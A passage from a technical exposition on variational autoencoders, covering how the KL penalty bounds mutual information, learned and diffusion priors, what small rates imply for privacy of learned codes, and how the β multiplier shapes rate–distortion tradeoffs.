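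Researchers have since applied learned priors to language models. In *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026) encode text into continuous codes and learn a flow prior over them. They compare their system with conventional language models of about two billion parameters. Because the encoder keeps changing while the prior trains, they add a penalty for drifting from a reference encoder.

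### Noise with an exact rate

The Echo noise of Brekelmans and colleagues, which removes the gap without a chosen prior, is an infinite sum over randomly drawn inputs x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on:

ε = f(x₀) + S(x₀)f(x₁) + S(x₀)S(x₁)f(x₂) + …

Substituting this into z = f(x) + S(x)ε gives a sum of the same form, with x in first place. The code and the noise therefore have the same distribution, which makes the average of −ln |S(x)| an exact formula for the mutual information in one dimension. The sum converges if f is bounded and |S| stays below 1. A code with zero information would need S = 1, so in practice the method has a minimum rate, and it performed worse near that minimum. At high rates, its distortion was three to five nats lower than the competing models' at equal rates.

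A learned prior provides most of Echo noise's advantage over a Gaussian prior. On Omniglot, the test value of rate plus distortion was 114.6 nats for Echo noise, 115.1 with a VampPrior and 117.0 for a standard variational autoencoder. On FashionMNIST, the VampPrior did slightly better than Echo noise. The Echo model's "exact" rate describes a population whose codes have a smooth density. On MNIST this rate was 26.4 nats, so it cannot be the index information, which is at most 11.0 nats for 60,000 training images. For a finite list of images at that rate, the entropies that cancel in the proof would both be minus infinity.

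### Diffusion priors and Unified Latents

A diffusion model is a more powerful learned prior. Training adds varying amounts of Gaussian noise to data, and a denoiser network learns to predict the clean data from the noisy version. The model then generates samples by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. *Unified Latents (UL)* (Heek, Hoogeboom and colleagues, 2026) trains such a prior together with the encoder and a diffusion decoder.

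Their encoder outputs a single point c for each image, without a learned variance. The system then adds a fixed amount of noise,

z₀ = α₀c + σ₀ε, with α₀ ≈ 1.0 and σ₀ ≈ 0.08,

and the decoder receives z₀. The diffusion prior uses the same noise level as its lowest. It starts from pure noise and stops at z₀, without ever trying to model the noiseless c. This match simplifies the penalty. The noise on the code is now the first stage of the noising process that the prior learns to reverse, so no separate term for the encoder's entropy is needed. An earlier design with a learned encoder variance required that term, which made training unstable.

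Let z_t be the code at noise level t, from t = 0 for the least noise to t = 1 for almost pure noise, and let λ(t) be the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, which starts at 5. Writing ĉ for the denoiser's prediction, the bound for one image is

KL(q(z₀|x) ‖ p(z₀)) ≤ E[−λ′(t) · ½e^λ(t) · ‖c − ĉ(z_t)‖²] + KL(q(z₁|x) ‖ N(0, I)),

where E averages over noise levels and noise draws. The right-hand side is the KL divergence between two whole noising paths, which is at least as large as the divergence between their endpoints at z₀. Averaged over images, it is an upper bound on the rate and therefore on the mutual information. What remains of the bound beyond the mutual information is the denoiser's avoidable error, apart from any mismatch at t = 1. A denoiser that made the best possible prediction at every noise level would bring the bound down to the information in z₀.

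The bound holds only if the prior's loss weights all noise levels as in this formula. Image generators usually give less weight to low noise levels, where the details hardly matter to the eye. An encoder trained with such a prior could put information at the discounted levels and pay too little for it. Heek and colleagues therefore keep the full weighting for the prior and use a discounted one only for the decoder. They also multiply the decoder's loss by a "loss factor", which is equivalent to reducing the weight on the KL term. For ImageNet pictures of 512 × 512 pixels, this factor controls the amount of information:

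| Loss factor | Bits per pixel in the code | Reconstruction fidelity (PSNR, dB) | FID, small generator | FID, medium generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.035 | 25.7 | 1.42 | 1.37 |
| 1.5 | 0.059 | 27.6 | 1.54 | 1.31 |
| 1.7 | 0.083 | 28.9 | 1.77 | 1.38 |
| 1.9 | 0.101 | 29.6 | 2.02 | 1.45 |
| 2.1 | 0.116 | 30.1 | 2.38 | 1.58 |

FID measures the distance between generated and real images in the features of a recognition network, and lower is better. More information in the code steadily improves reconstruction but makes the codes harder to generate, especially for a small model. The FID columns refer to a second diffusion model that Heek and colleagues train afterwards on the frozen codes, because the prior that supplies the bound does not produce good samples. On Kinetics-600, a video benchmark, their method set a new record with an FVD, the video counterpart of FID, of 1.3.

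At 0.059 bits per pixel, the bound is about 15,500 bits per image. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, so 20.3 bits are enough to identify which one a code came from. A prior that memorised the training set could reduce the penalty on those images to about 20 bits, but it would be useless on new ones. The 15,500-bit figure is informative because the prior has to cover images outside the training set.

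Heek and colleagues call their bound tight. They did not measure the mutual information independently, but a comparison with a normal prior supports the claim that their bound is tighter. At similar reconstruction quality, the codes trained with a normal prior came to 0.26 bits per dimension under a diffusion model fitted afterwards, against 0.079 for the codes trained with a diffusion prior. Under the normal prior itself, the first set of codes came to 0.39, which suggests that at least a third of that penalty came from mismatch between the prior and the codes. The fixed noise σ₀ also matters, because when they reduced it to about 0.007, the prior could no longer model the codes accurately and training moved nearly all the information into the decoder.

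The original latent diffusion models, on which Stable Diffusion is based, also have a KL penalty to a standard Gaussian, but with a small weight set by hand. Their decoder's training loss is not a likelihood, so it gives no natural way to weigh nats of rate against image errors. The rate is still an upper bound on the mutual information, since the proof holds for any weight. But because the small weight does little to reduce the rate, it can stay far above the mutual information, and the number of latent channels becomes the main limit on how much information the code holds. Heek and colleagues imitated this setup by regularising their encoder with a heavily discounted KL to a Gaussian and using a diffusion prior to measure the codes without influencing them. They had to cut the channels from 32 to 8 to get a reasonable result. Even then, the codes took 0.121 bits per pixel instead of 0.059,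 and the FID of the generated images rose from 1.54 to 7.80.

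## What a small penalty says about what a code reveals

A loose upper bound errs on the safe side. Whatever the gap, a code with a rate of 0.1 nats carries at most 0.1 nats about its input. The KL penalty therefore looks useful to anyone who wants to share codes without exposing the people behind the data. The reasoning from a small penalty to a discreet code has six premises:

1. A small average KL divergence means small mutual information.
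2. Small mutual information limits every guess about the input.
3. A limit on the average protects each input.
4. The penalty removes the sensitive part of the information.
5. The code that people store or share is the one that training penalised.
6. A rate measured in training also holds for new inputs.

The first two are theorems, and the other four can fail.

### From the rate to a limit on guessing

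The first premise is the bound I(X;Z) ≤ R, which requires a prior that does not depend on the input. Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) show the effect of violating this condition in *TEMPER*, where one code in their face-recognition model has a prior with a different mean for each gender. The average KL divergence from that prior is 0.03 nats, but they can only bound the information in the code by ln 2 + 0.03, or 0.72 nats, because gender can enter the code without increasing the KL divergence.

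The second premise rests on two classical results. Let S be any attribute of the input, such as a digit's class or a person's gender. If the encoder sees only x, then S can affect the code only through x, and the data processing inequality gives

I(S;Z) ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ R.

Fano's inequality turns this into an error rate. Suppose S has m possible values and an observer guesses it from z with error probability e. Then

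H(S|Z) ≤ h(e) + e ln(m − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. The right-hand side is the most information anyone would need to correct the guess: first whether it was wrong, which takes at most h(e), and then, in the fraction e of cases where it was, which of the other m − 1 values is right.

Ten equally likely classes have an entropy of 3.32 bits. If the code carries at most 1 bit, at least 2.32 bits of uncertainty remain, and the inequality then requires an error rate of at least 42%. Other limits on the information give these ceilings on accuracy:

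| Information in the code, at most | Best accuracy, ten equal classes | Best accuracy, two equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 10% | 50% |
| 0.01 bits | 14% | 56% |
| 0.1 bits | 23% | 68% |
| 1 bit | 58% | 100% |
| 2 bits | 81% | 100% |

A code that copies the class with evenly spread errors reaches these figures, so no general limit can be lower. Alemi and colleagues' results on MNIST are consistent with this calculation, as their classifiers' error rate rose sharply once the penalty pushed the information below 3.32 bits.

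Most trained autoencoders have rates far above this range. The 20-dimensional MNIST model from the previous section had a rate of 20.2 nats, or 29 bits, which is enough to give each of half a billion people a different number. At that rate, Fano's inequality does not rule out guessing any ordinary attribute perfectly.

Fano's inequality also lets us use an attacker's accuracy to set a lower bound on the information in a code. As Öztürk and colleagues point out, an attacker who beats chance proves that the code contains some information about the attribute. If a classifier identifies one of two equally common genders 96% of the time, the code must hold at least 0.76 bits about gender. A failed attack doesn't prove that the information is absent, because a better attacker might succeed. A small rate is therefore stronger evidence that the code reveals little, provided the rate is for the code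 that the observer sees.

### Averages and individual inputs

Suppose one input in a thousand comes from a patient with a rare disease, and the code is a single flag, 1 for that input and 0 for the others. With a prior that matches these frequencies, the KL divergence is ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, for the rare input and 0.001 nats for each other input. The average is 0.0079 nats, or 0.0114 bits. A designer who looked only at this average would miss that the code exposes the patient with certainty. Fano's inequality doesn't help detect this either, because an observer who always guesses "no disease" is already right 99.9% of the time.

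A Gaussian encoder can do nearly the same by outputting the standard Gaussian prior for ordinary inputs and a Gaussian with mean 8 and standard deviation 1 for the rare one. The rare input then has a penalty of 32 nats, which adds only 0.032 nats to the average. A code above 5 comes from the rare input more than 99.9% of the time. In a standard variational autoencoder, this is worthwhile whenever it improves the reconstruction term for that input by more than 32 nats. Unusual inputs could plausibly gain that much, since a decoder fitted to ordinary ones reconstructs them badly without information from the code.

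A ceiling on every input gives a stronger guarantee. Suppose that

KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)) ≤ C for every x.

If the KL penalty is at most C for every input, its average is at most C however often each input occurs, so the mutual information is at most C for any distribution of inputs. This matters when the observer has background knowledge. Someone who already knows that a photograph shows one of two people needs only 1 bit to tell which, and the code could reveal that bit even if the average penalty over the whole population is low. A limit of 0.1 bits on every input also applies to this pair. If the two people are equally likely, the observer will guess correctly at most 68% of the time.

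The standard objective penalises the average KL divergence but sets no upper limit on the divergence. A designer can build a limit into the encoder. If the network can only output means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 0.5 and 1, the Gaussian penalty is at most 0.818 nats per coordinate. Ten coordinates then carry at most 8.2 nats of information about the input, whatever the training data or the weights.

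Even this guarantee is an average over the encoder's noise. Suppose an encoder has a million equally likely inputs, and its code is blank 99% of the time and the input's serial number otherwise. With the best prior, the KL divergence for every input is only 0.01 × ln 1,000,000 = 0.138 nats, yet on average one code in a hundred identifies its input exactly. A designer who cannot accept that risk has to limit what each possible code value reveals, and no limit on a KL divergence does that.

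### The amount of information and the choice of it

A binary attribute carries at most 1 bit. A rate of 20 nats is about 29 bits, enough to encode the attribute 28 times, and even a limit of exactly 1 bit allows a code that contains only the attribute. The KL penalty limits how much information the code carries, while the rest of the objective determines which information is useful enough to keep. In a photograph of a face, gender affects many pixels, so training an encoder for reconstruction favors keeping it.

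Training a classifier under the same penalty favors codes that omit details unrelated to the label. Alemi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional codes for 1,000 MNIST test images and found that, at a moderate penalty, codes for different images of the same digit overlapped heavily while the digits stayed distinguishable. They concluded that an outsider would have difficulty inferring which image a code represents. The plot supports this for noisy codes, although they did not test it with an attack in that experiment. The plot does not show that codes hide attributes that help predict the label, and training rewards the encoder for keeping those attributes.

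To remove a particular attribute from the code, the designer has to name it. The variational fair autoencoder, published by Louizos and colleagues in 2016, penalises differences between the code distributions of the groups that the named attribute defines. It measures these differences with the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares averages of many functions of the code across groups. If the distributions match exactly, no classifier can use the code to tell the groups apart.

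Moyer, Gao and colleagues reached the same goal with information bounds in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018). Their method follows from the split of information introduced earlier for labels. With S as the sensitive attribute,

I(Z;S) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|S).

The rate R is an upper bound on the first term on the right. The second term needs a lower bound, which a decoder can supply if it receives S along with the code. Let D_S be the average of −ln p(x|z,s), the distortion of that decoder. Then I(X;Z|S) ≥ H(X|S) − D_S, and so

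I(Z;S) ≤ R + D_S − H(X|S).

H(X|S) depends only on the data, so training only needs to reduce R + D_S. Since the decoder already has the attribute, a copy of it in the code would add to the rate without improving the reconstruction. The designer needs the attribute labels only during training. For data such as images, H(X|S) is unknown, so we can lower the bound through training but can't calculate from it how many nats about S remain.

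*Trustworthy Representation Learning via Information Funnels and Bottlenecks* (2022) combines the same KL bound with a predictor that also receives the attribute. A user can then hold the code fixed, change the attribute and see how the prediction changes.

The main alternative is adversarial training, in which a second network tries to predict S from z while the encoder tries to make it fail. *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) derives this method from

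I(Z;S) ≥ H(S) + E[ln q(s|z)],

where q(s|z) is the second network's prediction. Because this is a lower bound, the encoder can reduce it by exploiting that network's weaknesses while the attribute stays in the code. Öztürk and colleagues observed exactly this. In one version of their model, the classifier used in training identified gender at most 51.8% of the time, barely above chance. A new classifier, trained afterwards on the finished templates, managed at least 62.2%.

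### The mean is outside the bound

The penalty applies to the noisy code z = μ + σε, but many users discard the noise. *Improving VAE-based Representation Learning* (2022) lists three common ways to represent an input: a sample from the encoder's distribution, the distribution's most likely point, and an embedding of the whole distribution. For a Gaussian, the most likely point is the mean μ. For example, in *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning*, Jeong, Kim and Hero (2025) train an image encoder with a KL penalty on noisy codes and then give the means to a classifier. Using the means is sensible for accuracy, since the noise only blurs the code. But without noise the mutual information is generally infinite, as the first section explained, so the rate no longer limits what an observer can learn.

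Öztürk and colleagues prove that if every coordinate of the code has noise with the same standard deviation, the information about an attribute S in the noisy code is at most the sum over coordinates of the Gaussian-channel formula from the first section. If all the means are divided by 100 and the noise is unchanged, a coordinate whose mean had the same variance as the noise contributes 0.00005 nats to the bound instead of 0.347. The information in μ does not change, because multiplying by 100 recovers the original means. Training can thus make the noisy code almost uninformative while the mean still reveals the attribute in full.

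In *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026) found this effect in the collapsed dimensions of trained models. A dimension of the code is collapsed when its mean hardly varies from input to input and its KL penalty is therefore close to zero. In one model trained on dSprites, a set of pictures of simple shapes in different sizes, orientations and positions, 118 of the 128 latent dimensions collapsed. A simple classifier given only the means of those 118 dimensions identified the shape 53.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. With sampled codes instead of means, accuracy on collapsed dimensions fell to chance.

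In a collapsed dimension, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1, while the average means of different classes are only about 0.01 apart. So with two equally common classes and one such dimension, the best guess from a noisy code is right 50.2% of the time, but without the noise, a classifier can use large weights to magnify the difference.

The 53.7% comes from a single model with far more dimensions than its data required. In standard ten-dimensional models trained on smallNORB, a set of toy photographs, a classifier that used only the collapsed means reached 23.7% accuracy, close to the 21.2% from always guessing the most common of the five categories. Accuracy from the collapsed means alone was much higher, at 67.7%, in models whose encoder receives the category and whose prior depends on it. Such a prior exempts the category from the penalty, so those models violate the first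 premise as well as the fifth.

Repeated sampling weakens the protection in the same way. If a system encodes the same input k times with fresh noise and releases every result, the penalties add up, and the limit on the total information becomes kR. An observer who averages 10,000 of these codes reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, as small as the difference between the classes above. Encoding each input once and storing the result avoids this problem.

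### Leakage measured in face templates

An attacker may try to reconstruct the whole input or to predict one attribute. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) treats these as separate threats and notes that to infer an attribute, the attacker needs the codes, the attribute's values for some of the same records, and a way to match codes to values. The attacker can then use ordinary supervised learning to predict the attribute from the codes. A variational autoencoder's decoder is already a reconstruction attack, and the distortion measures how well it works.

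Öztürk and colleagues measured attribute inference in face recognition. A recognition network turns a photograph into a list of 512 numbers, which the system stores as a template. Their method, TEMPER, replaces this list with a shorter template learned with a variational autoencoder. The new template is the encoder's mean, rescaled to length 1. The noisy sample goes only to the decoder during training, so the KL bound does not cover what the system stores.

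They trained four kinds of attacker on labelled templates and tested them on people not in the attackers' training data. The table gives the accuracy of the best attacker, averaged over the two genders, so chance is 50%. The last column gives the share of same-person pairs that the system accepts when it wrongly accepts one different-person pair in a thousand.

| Template | Gender accuracy of best attacker | Same-person pairs accepted |
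|---|---|---|
| Original, 512 dimensions | 96.0% | 97.6% |
| 42 principal components, no autoencoder | 70.7% | 92.0% |
| 42 dimensions, KL terms, no privacy loss | 66.6% | 93.2% |
| 480 dimensions, privacy loss on the noisy sample | 82.3% | 66.4% |
| 42 dimensions, full TEMPER, privacy loss on the template | 51.7% | 81.0% |
| The same without the autoencoder and its KL terms | 52.6% | 81.1% |

In the third row, leakage drops sharply for a model with a KL penalty and no loss aimed at gender, but little of the drop can be attributed to the penalty. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, achieved most of the drop just by cutting 512 dimensions to 42. The KL terms also had a small weight in the objective, so the experiment does not show what a heavy penalty would do.

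The privacy loss rewards the encoder when a gender classifier is uncertain. When the loss was applied to the noisy sample, gender could still be read from the mean 82.3% of the time. The rescaling argument predicts this result, but the comparison with TEMPER is not clean because that model also had a nonlinear encoder and many more dimensions. When the loss was applied to the template itself, the best attacker performed close to chance. Removing the autoencoder and its KL terms then raised leakage by only 0.9 percentage points, but the attacker stayed near chance in only one of three training runs, compared with all three when they were included.

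The deep variational privacy funnel, one of the older methods in the comparison, keeps the noise by decoding each template from a sampled code. It uses variational bounds to trade the information kept about the face against the information revealed about gender. At a gender accuracy of 70% or less, the better of its two implementations accepted 65.8% of same-person pairs, compared with 82.3% for plain principal components. When gender accuracy was near chance, it accepted only 8.2%. Limiting information with noise reduced leakage here, but it also removed much of the information about identity.

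Some of that loss is unavoidable. If a template determines who someone is, and each person has one recorded gender, then the template also determines the gender. No method can keep all the information about identity while removing the information about gender. TEMPER's figures also depend on the attackers. When Öztürk and colleagues trained attackers on data more like the test data, their accuracy at predicting ethnicity from the two least leaky versions rose to 28.7% and 30.0%, where chance is 25%.

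### Rates on new inputs

An encoder fitted to its training inputs may have a lower average penalty on them than on others. Jeong and colleagues bound this difference. Given N training inputs drawn independently from one distribution, they show that with high probability

average KL on the population − average KL on the training set ≤ a constant × 1/√N,

up to logarithmic factors. The result holds at once for every encoder in a class of networks with bounded weights. That matters because training chooses the encoder after seeing the data. With four times as many inputs, the limit on the gap is about half as large.

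The theorem gives a rate of improvement but no usable number for a realistic network. Its constant includes a factor η = B + (1 + e^B)/2, where B is the maximum length of the encoder's output vector. If B is 10, η is about 11,000. For the 60,000 MNIST training images, √N is about 245, so η/√N is about 45, and the theorem multiplies this by further factors.

Checking held-out inputs directly is more informative but can miss rare cases. If one input in 100,000 has a very large KL divergence, a test on 10,000 inputs has a 90% chance of containing no such input.

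Neither method covers inputs from a different source. The theorem assumes that new inputs follow the training distribution, and a held-out set usually comes from that distribution. The KL penalty affects the encoder only during training, so the trained encoder can still produce a mean far from the prior's for an unfamiliar input. For the one-dimensional encoder from the earlier table with a² = 0.99 and s² = 0.01, the rate and the mutual information are both 2.30 nats when inputs have a standard deviation of 1. If later inputs have a standard deviation of 3, the rate rises to 6.26 nats and the mutual information to 3.40. The new rate is still a valid upper bound, but the 2.30 nats measured in training is not. A ceiling built into the encoder's outputs would still hold, because it applies to every input.

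## What the multiplier on the penalty does

The standard objective, D + R, trades a nat of rate for a nat of distortion at par. To get codes that hold less information, or more, a designer can multiply the rate by a positive number β and minimise

D + βR.

Researchers call a VAE trained with a multiplier β on the KL penalty a β-VAE. The bound I(X;Z) ≤ R holds for every β, but β changes where training converges. Finding that point also requires a lower bound on the mutual information.

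### The sandwich bound and the rate-distortion plane

The upper bound came from putting the prior in place of the aggregated posterior, which is too expensive to compute. The lower bound puts the decoder in place of another intractable distribution, q(x|z), which describes the inputs that could lie behind a code z given the encoder. The average of −ln q(x|z) is the remaining uncertainty, H(X|Z). The distortion is the average of −ln p(x|z), so

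D = H(X|Z) + E[KL(q(x|z) ‖ p(x|z))].

Call the last term the decoder gap. It is never negative, so D ≥ H(X|Z). Writing H for the entropy of the data and using I(X;Z) = H − H(X|Z) gives

H − D ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ R.

A low distortion therefore proves that the code holds a lot of information, and a low rate proves that it holds little. Adding the exact expressions for D and R gives

D + R = H + decoder gap + marginal KL,

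so D + R can never fall below the entropy of the data.

Alemi and colleagues plot models in a plane with the rate R on the horizontal axis and the distortion D on the vertical axis. For discrete data, such as black-and-white images, neither quantity can be negative, and no model can lie below the line D + R = H, which runs from the upper left to the lower right. At the upper end, where R = 0 and D = H, the code is empty and the decoder describes the data perfectly without it. At the lower end, where R = H and D = 0, the code contains the whole input and the decoder recovers it exactly. A poorer prior moves a model to the right of the line, and a poorer decoder moves it upwards.

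Networks of limited size usually cannot reach the line. The best points they can reach form a curve that lies above the line and also falls from left to right.

### β as a slope

Suppose the designer wants the lowest distortion D available at a rate R of at most r. The method of Lagrange multipliers replaces the limit with a penalty, giving the objective D + β(R − r). For a fixed β, the term βr is constant, so minimising this is the same as minimising D + βR. Each β corresponds to some limit on the rate, although the designer rarely knows which one before training.

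In the plane, points with the same value of D + βR lie on a straight line of slope −β. Minimising the objective means sliding this line down and to the left until it only just touches the curve. If the curve is smooth at that point, the two slopes agree:

dD/dR = −β.

One more nat of rate would then reduce the distortion by β nats. At β = 4, extra rate is worthwhile only if each nat of it reduces the distortion by at least four nats.

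A larger β can never raise the rate, provided that training finds the best solution. Let (R₁, D₁) be best at β₁ and (R₂, D₂) best at β₂. Then

D₁ + β₁R₁ ≤ D₂ + β₁R₂ and D₂ + β₂R₂ ≤ D₁ + β₂R₁.

Adding these inequalities and cancelling the distortions gives (β₁ − β₂)(R₁ − R₂) ≤ 0, so a larger β never gives a higher rate. How far the rate falls depends on the shape of the rate–distortion curve. Where the curve is almost straight, a small change in β moves the solution a long way. If the curve is not convex, no value of β reaches the points above its lower convex hull.

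### A linear Gaussian example

Let the data have three independent Gaussian directions, with variances 4, 1 and 0.25. The encoder and decoder are linear, with one latent coordinate per direction, and the decoder's noise has a fixed variance σ² = 0.5.

Reconstructing a Gaussian direction of variance v with a mean squared error m takes at least ½ ln(v/m) nats. A linear encoder achieves this minimum with pooled codes that match the standard Gaussian prior, so in this example the rate equals the mutual information. The direction also adds m/(2σ²) to the distortion, apart from a constant. Training therefore chooses m to minimise

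m/(2σ²) + (β/2) ln(v/m).

Setting the derivative to zero gives m = βσ², which is valid only if the direction's variance v exceeds β times the decoder noise variance σ². If it does, the encoder uses the direction at a rate of ½ ln(v/(βσ²)). Otherwise, the encoder leaves the direction out, the decoder outputs the direction's mean, and the error is v.

| β | βσ² | Rate, variance 4 | Rate, variance 1 | Rate, variance 0.25 | Total rate, nats | Total squared error |
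|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 1.73 | 1.04 | 0.35 | 3.12 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.04 | 0.35 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 3.25 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.25 |

As β rises, the directions drop out in order of increasing variance, at β = 0.5, 2 and 8. The slope rule also holds, because a small increase ΔR in the rate of a direction in use lowers its squared error by 2mΔR. This lowers the distortion by mΔR/σ², which equals βΔR.

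### β and the decoder's variance

Only the product βσ² appears in these rates. A model with β = 1 and σ² = 0.5 learns the same codes as one with β = 0.5 and σ² = 1, or with β = 5 and σ² = 0.1. This is true of any Gaussian decoder with a fixed variance, linear or not. Its distortion is the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant, so multiplying the whole objective by σ² turns it into

½ (squared error) + βσ²R.

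Many practitioners train with a plain squared error, which is equivalent to fixing the decoder variance σ² at 1, and then tune β. Rybkin, Daniilidis and Levine (2020) point out in *Simple and Effective VAE Training with Calibrated Decoders* that tuning β this way amounts to tuning σ² in an ordinary variational autoencoder. They give the conversion as σ² = β/2, but the two objectives they compare imply σ² = β.

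A β of 1 therefore has no absolute meaning. Multiplying all the data by ten multiplies their variances by 100, so β must be 100 times larger to produce the same codes with the same decoder variance. Software conventions also change the effective β. Rybkin and colleagues observe that common implementations average the losses over dimensions instead of summing them. A colour image of 28 × 28 pixels has 2,352 values. If a program averages the squared error over these values but sums the KL penalty over the latent coordinates, a nominal β of 1 is equivalent to a β of 1,176 for a decoder with unit variance.

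The choice between β and σ² still affects the data the model generates. In the linear example, the generated variance along a direction in use is v + (1 − β)σ². With β = 4 and σ² = 0.5, the direction with variance 4 has a generated variance of only 2.5. With β = 1 and σ² = 2, the codes are the same but the generated variance is correct. This is the argument for a calibrated decoder, one whose predicted uncertainty matches its actual errors. For a single variance shared by all pixels, the best value is the mean squared error, which Rybkin and colleagues recompute at every training step in one version of their method.

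A test of this idea on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, compared hand-set values of β with a learned shared variance. Lower is better in both columns, and the bound can be negative because the data are continuous.

| β | Bound on −ln p(x), nats | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 21 | 44.5 |
| 0.01 | −3,186 | 27.9 |
| 0.1 | −1,223 | 28.3 |
| 1 | 1,381 | 70.4 |
| 10 | 4,056 | 219.3 |
| 0.006 (learned) | −3,333 | 22.3 |

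The learned variance corresponds to a β close to the best hand-set one. The hand-set values are a factor of ten apart, so some of the learned variance's advantage may come from finer tuning, but learning it took only one training run. Rybkin and colleagues also estimated the two parts of the rate, the mutual information and the marginal KL. Lowering β raised the mutual information, but below a certain value it also raised the marginal KL steeply. The learned variance corresponds to a β near that value. Learning a separate variance for every pixel worked much worse, with an FID of 114.7, perhaps because training favored the pixels that were easiest to predict.

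### Why β = 1 can be indifferent to information

Substituting the exact expressions for D and R into the objective gives

D + βR = H + (β − 1) I(X;Z) + decoder gap + β × marginal KL.

Altabaa and Lafferty (2026) prove a conditional version of this as a lemma in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*. In their setting, a language model answers a prompt, the code stands for the strategy behind the answer, and the prior over codes is learned and depends on the prompt. In their formula, the coefficient β − 1 again multiplies the information term, which is now the information the code carries about the answer beyond what the prompt provides.

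If the networks are flexible enough to make both gaps zero at any level of information, the amount of information in the code affects the objective only through the term (β − 1) I(X;Z). The objective is then lowest at maximum information when β is below 1 and at zero information when β is above 1. At β = 1, it is the same for every amount. The best curve in the plane is the straight line D + R = H, with slope −1. Changing β therefore gives gradual control over the amount of information only when the networks have limits that make the gaps change with that amount.

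In the linear example, the fixed decoder noise is such a limit. If training also sets σ², then at β = 1 every σ² of 0.25 or less fits the data perfectly and gives the same D + R. The rate is 2.08 nats at σ² = 0.25 and 8.99 nats at σ² = 0.0025. At β = 0.9, training would shrink σ² towards zero and the rate would grow without limit. At β = 2, σ² would settle at 1.25, with a rate of 0.24 nats. So β and σ² are interchangeable only while σ² is fixed. *Beta-Sigma VAE* (2024) makes the same distinction. It first computes the optimal variance, which belongs to an objective with β = 1, and then reintroduces β as a separate setting.

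*Taming VAEs* (Rezende and Viola, 2018) shows that a learned σ converges to zero in a sufficiently flexible model. Rybkin and colleagues found a shared variance stable in practice, presumably because their networks had limited flexibility. Limiting the code has the same effect in the linear example. With two latent coordinates instead of three, the code cannot cover the direction of smallest variance, and the best σ² at β = 1 is exactly 0.25 rather than zero.

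Alemi and colleagues built a small problem to show this indifference. A hidden coin lands on one side 70% of the time. Each side has its own Gaussian distribution, from which the program draws a number and sorts it into one of 30 bins. The noise is set so that the bin carries 0.5 nats of information about the coin. The model sees only the bins, and its code can take 30 values, so it can either copy the input or ignore the code. Trained on the ELBO, it matched the distribution of the data but learned a rate of only 0.0002 nats. When the same model was trained to minimise distortion at a rate of 0.5 nats, it reached 0.4999 nats, and its codes formed two clusters with about 70% and 30% of the probability, like the coin. Dozens of random initialisations gave essentially the same results. However, the 0.5-nat target was based on the true process, which a designer with real data does not know.

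Setting β below 1 encourages the code to carry information but doesn't specify what that information should be about. Altabaa and Lafferty tried values of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 on algorithmic problems with several known solution strategies. Standard objectives did poorly at all three values when judged on both the validity of the model's answers and the code's alignment with the strategies. Their own objective, which puts more weight on words that the original model predicted poorly, succeeded once β was small enough.

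### The MNIST experiment

In 2017, Alemi and colleagues mapped the plane with real networks. They combined two encoders, two decoders and three priors into 12 architectures and trained them on black-and-white MNIST digits in 209 runs, with values of β from 0.1 to 10. The simpler decoder treats the pixels as independent given the code. The more powerful one is autoregressive. It predicts each pixel from the code and the pixels before it, so it can model digits well even without the code.

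The lowest D + R in any run was 80.2 nats, at a rate of zero. Since D + R cannot be less than the entropy of the data, that entropy is at most 80.2 nats. Four runs of a single architecture, with the simple encoder, the autoregressive decoder and a VampPrior, show the effect of β:

| β | Rate R, nats | Distortion D, nats | D + R, nats | What the reconstruction keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | Nearly every pixel |
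| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 | The digit and its style |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | The digit and its stroke width |
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | Nothing specific to the input |

By the slope rule, the average slope between two solutions on a convex curve should lie between their values of β. In these figures, distortion rises by 1.05 nats per nat of reduction in rate from β = 1.0 to 1.10, and by 0.58 from β = 0.15 to 1.0, both within range. From β = 0.1 to 0.15 it rises by 0.09, slightly below the range, so at least one of those runs probably stopped short of its best solution.

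At β = 0.1 the rate is 156 nats, but a code cannot hold more information about the digits than they contain, which is at most about 80 nats. At least about 76 nats of the rate is therefore marginal KL, even though the prior was learned. Digits decoded from random draws from that prior were very poor, as expected from such a mismatch.

The sandwich bound also helps to interpret the change from β = 0.1 to β = 0.15. If the entropy is close to 80.2 nats, the code holds at most about 80.2 nats of information at β = 0.1 and at least 72.1 at β = 0.15, so it loses no more than about 8 nats. The rate fell by 36 nats, so most of what the heavier penalty removed was mismatch with the prior.

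Between β = 1.0 and 1.10, the code lost all its information about the input, while the sum of distortion and rate (D + R) changed by only 0.3 nats. The rate-distortion curve is nearly straight there because the autoregressive decoder comes close to the ideal of unlimited capacity. On Omniglot, 14 models had D + R within one nat of the best model's, yet their rates ranged from 0.0074 to 10.92 nats. Alemi and colleagues therefore recommend reporting rate and distortion separately.

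The choice of decoder mattered mainly at low rates, where simpler decoders did systematically worse. Above about 22 nats, the best results from simpler and more complex decoders were similar. Changing the encoder or the prior produced no consistent trend in the plane.

### Setting the rate or the error directly

Because β sets a slope, the designer learns the resulting rate only after training. One alternative is to choose a target rate r and minimise D + |R − r|, as Alemi and colleagues did with the coin. This reaches points on a straight stretch of the curve that no β can single out. But on the ideal line D + R = H, a weight of one on |R − r| only stops the rate from falling below r. The objective equals H − r at every rate above the target, so the designer needs a larger weight to prevent overshooting. Braithwaite and Kleijn (2018), in *Bounded Information Rate Variational Autoencoders*,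 object more generally that a penalty for missing the target does not guarantee that the model will meet it.

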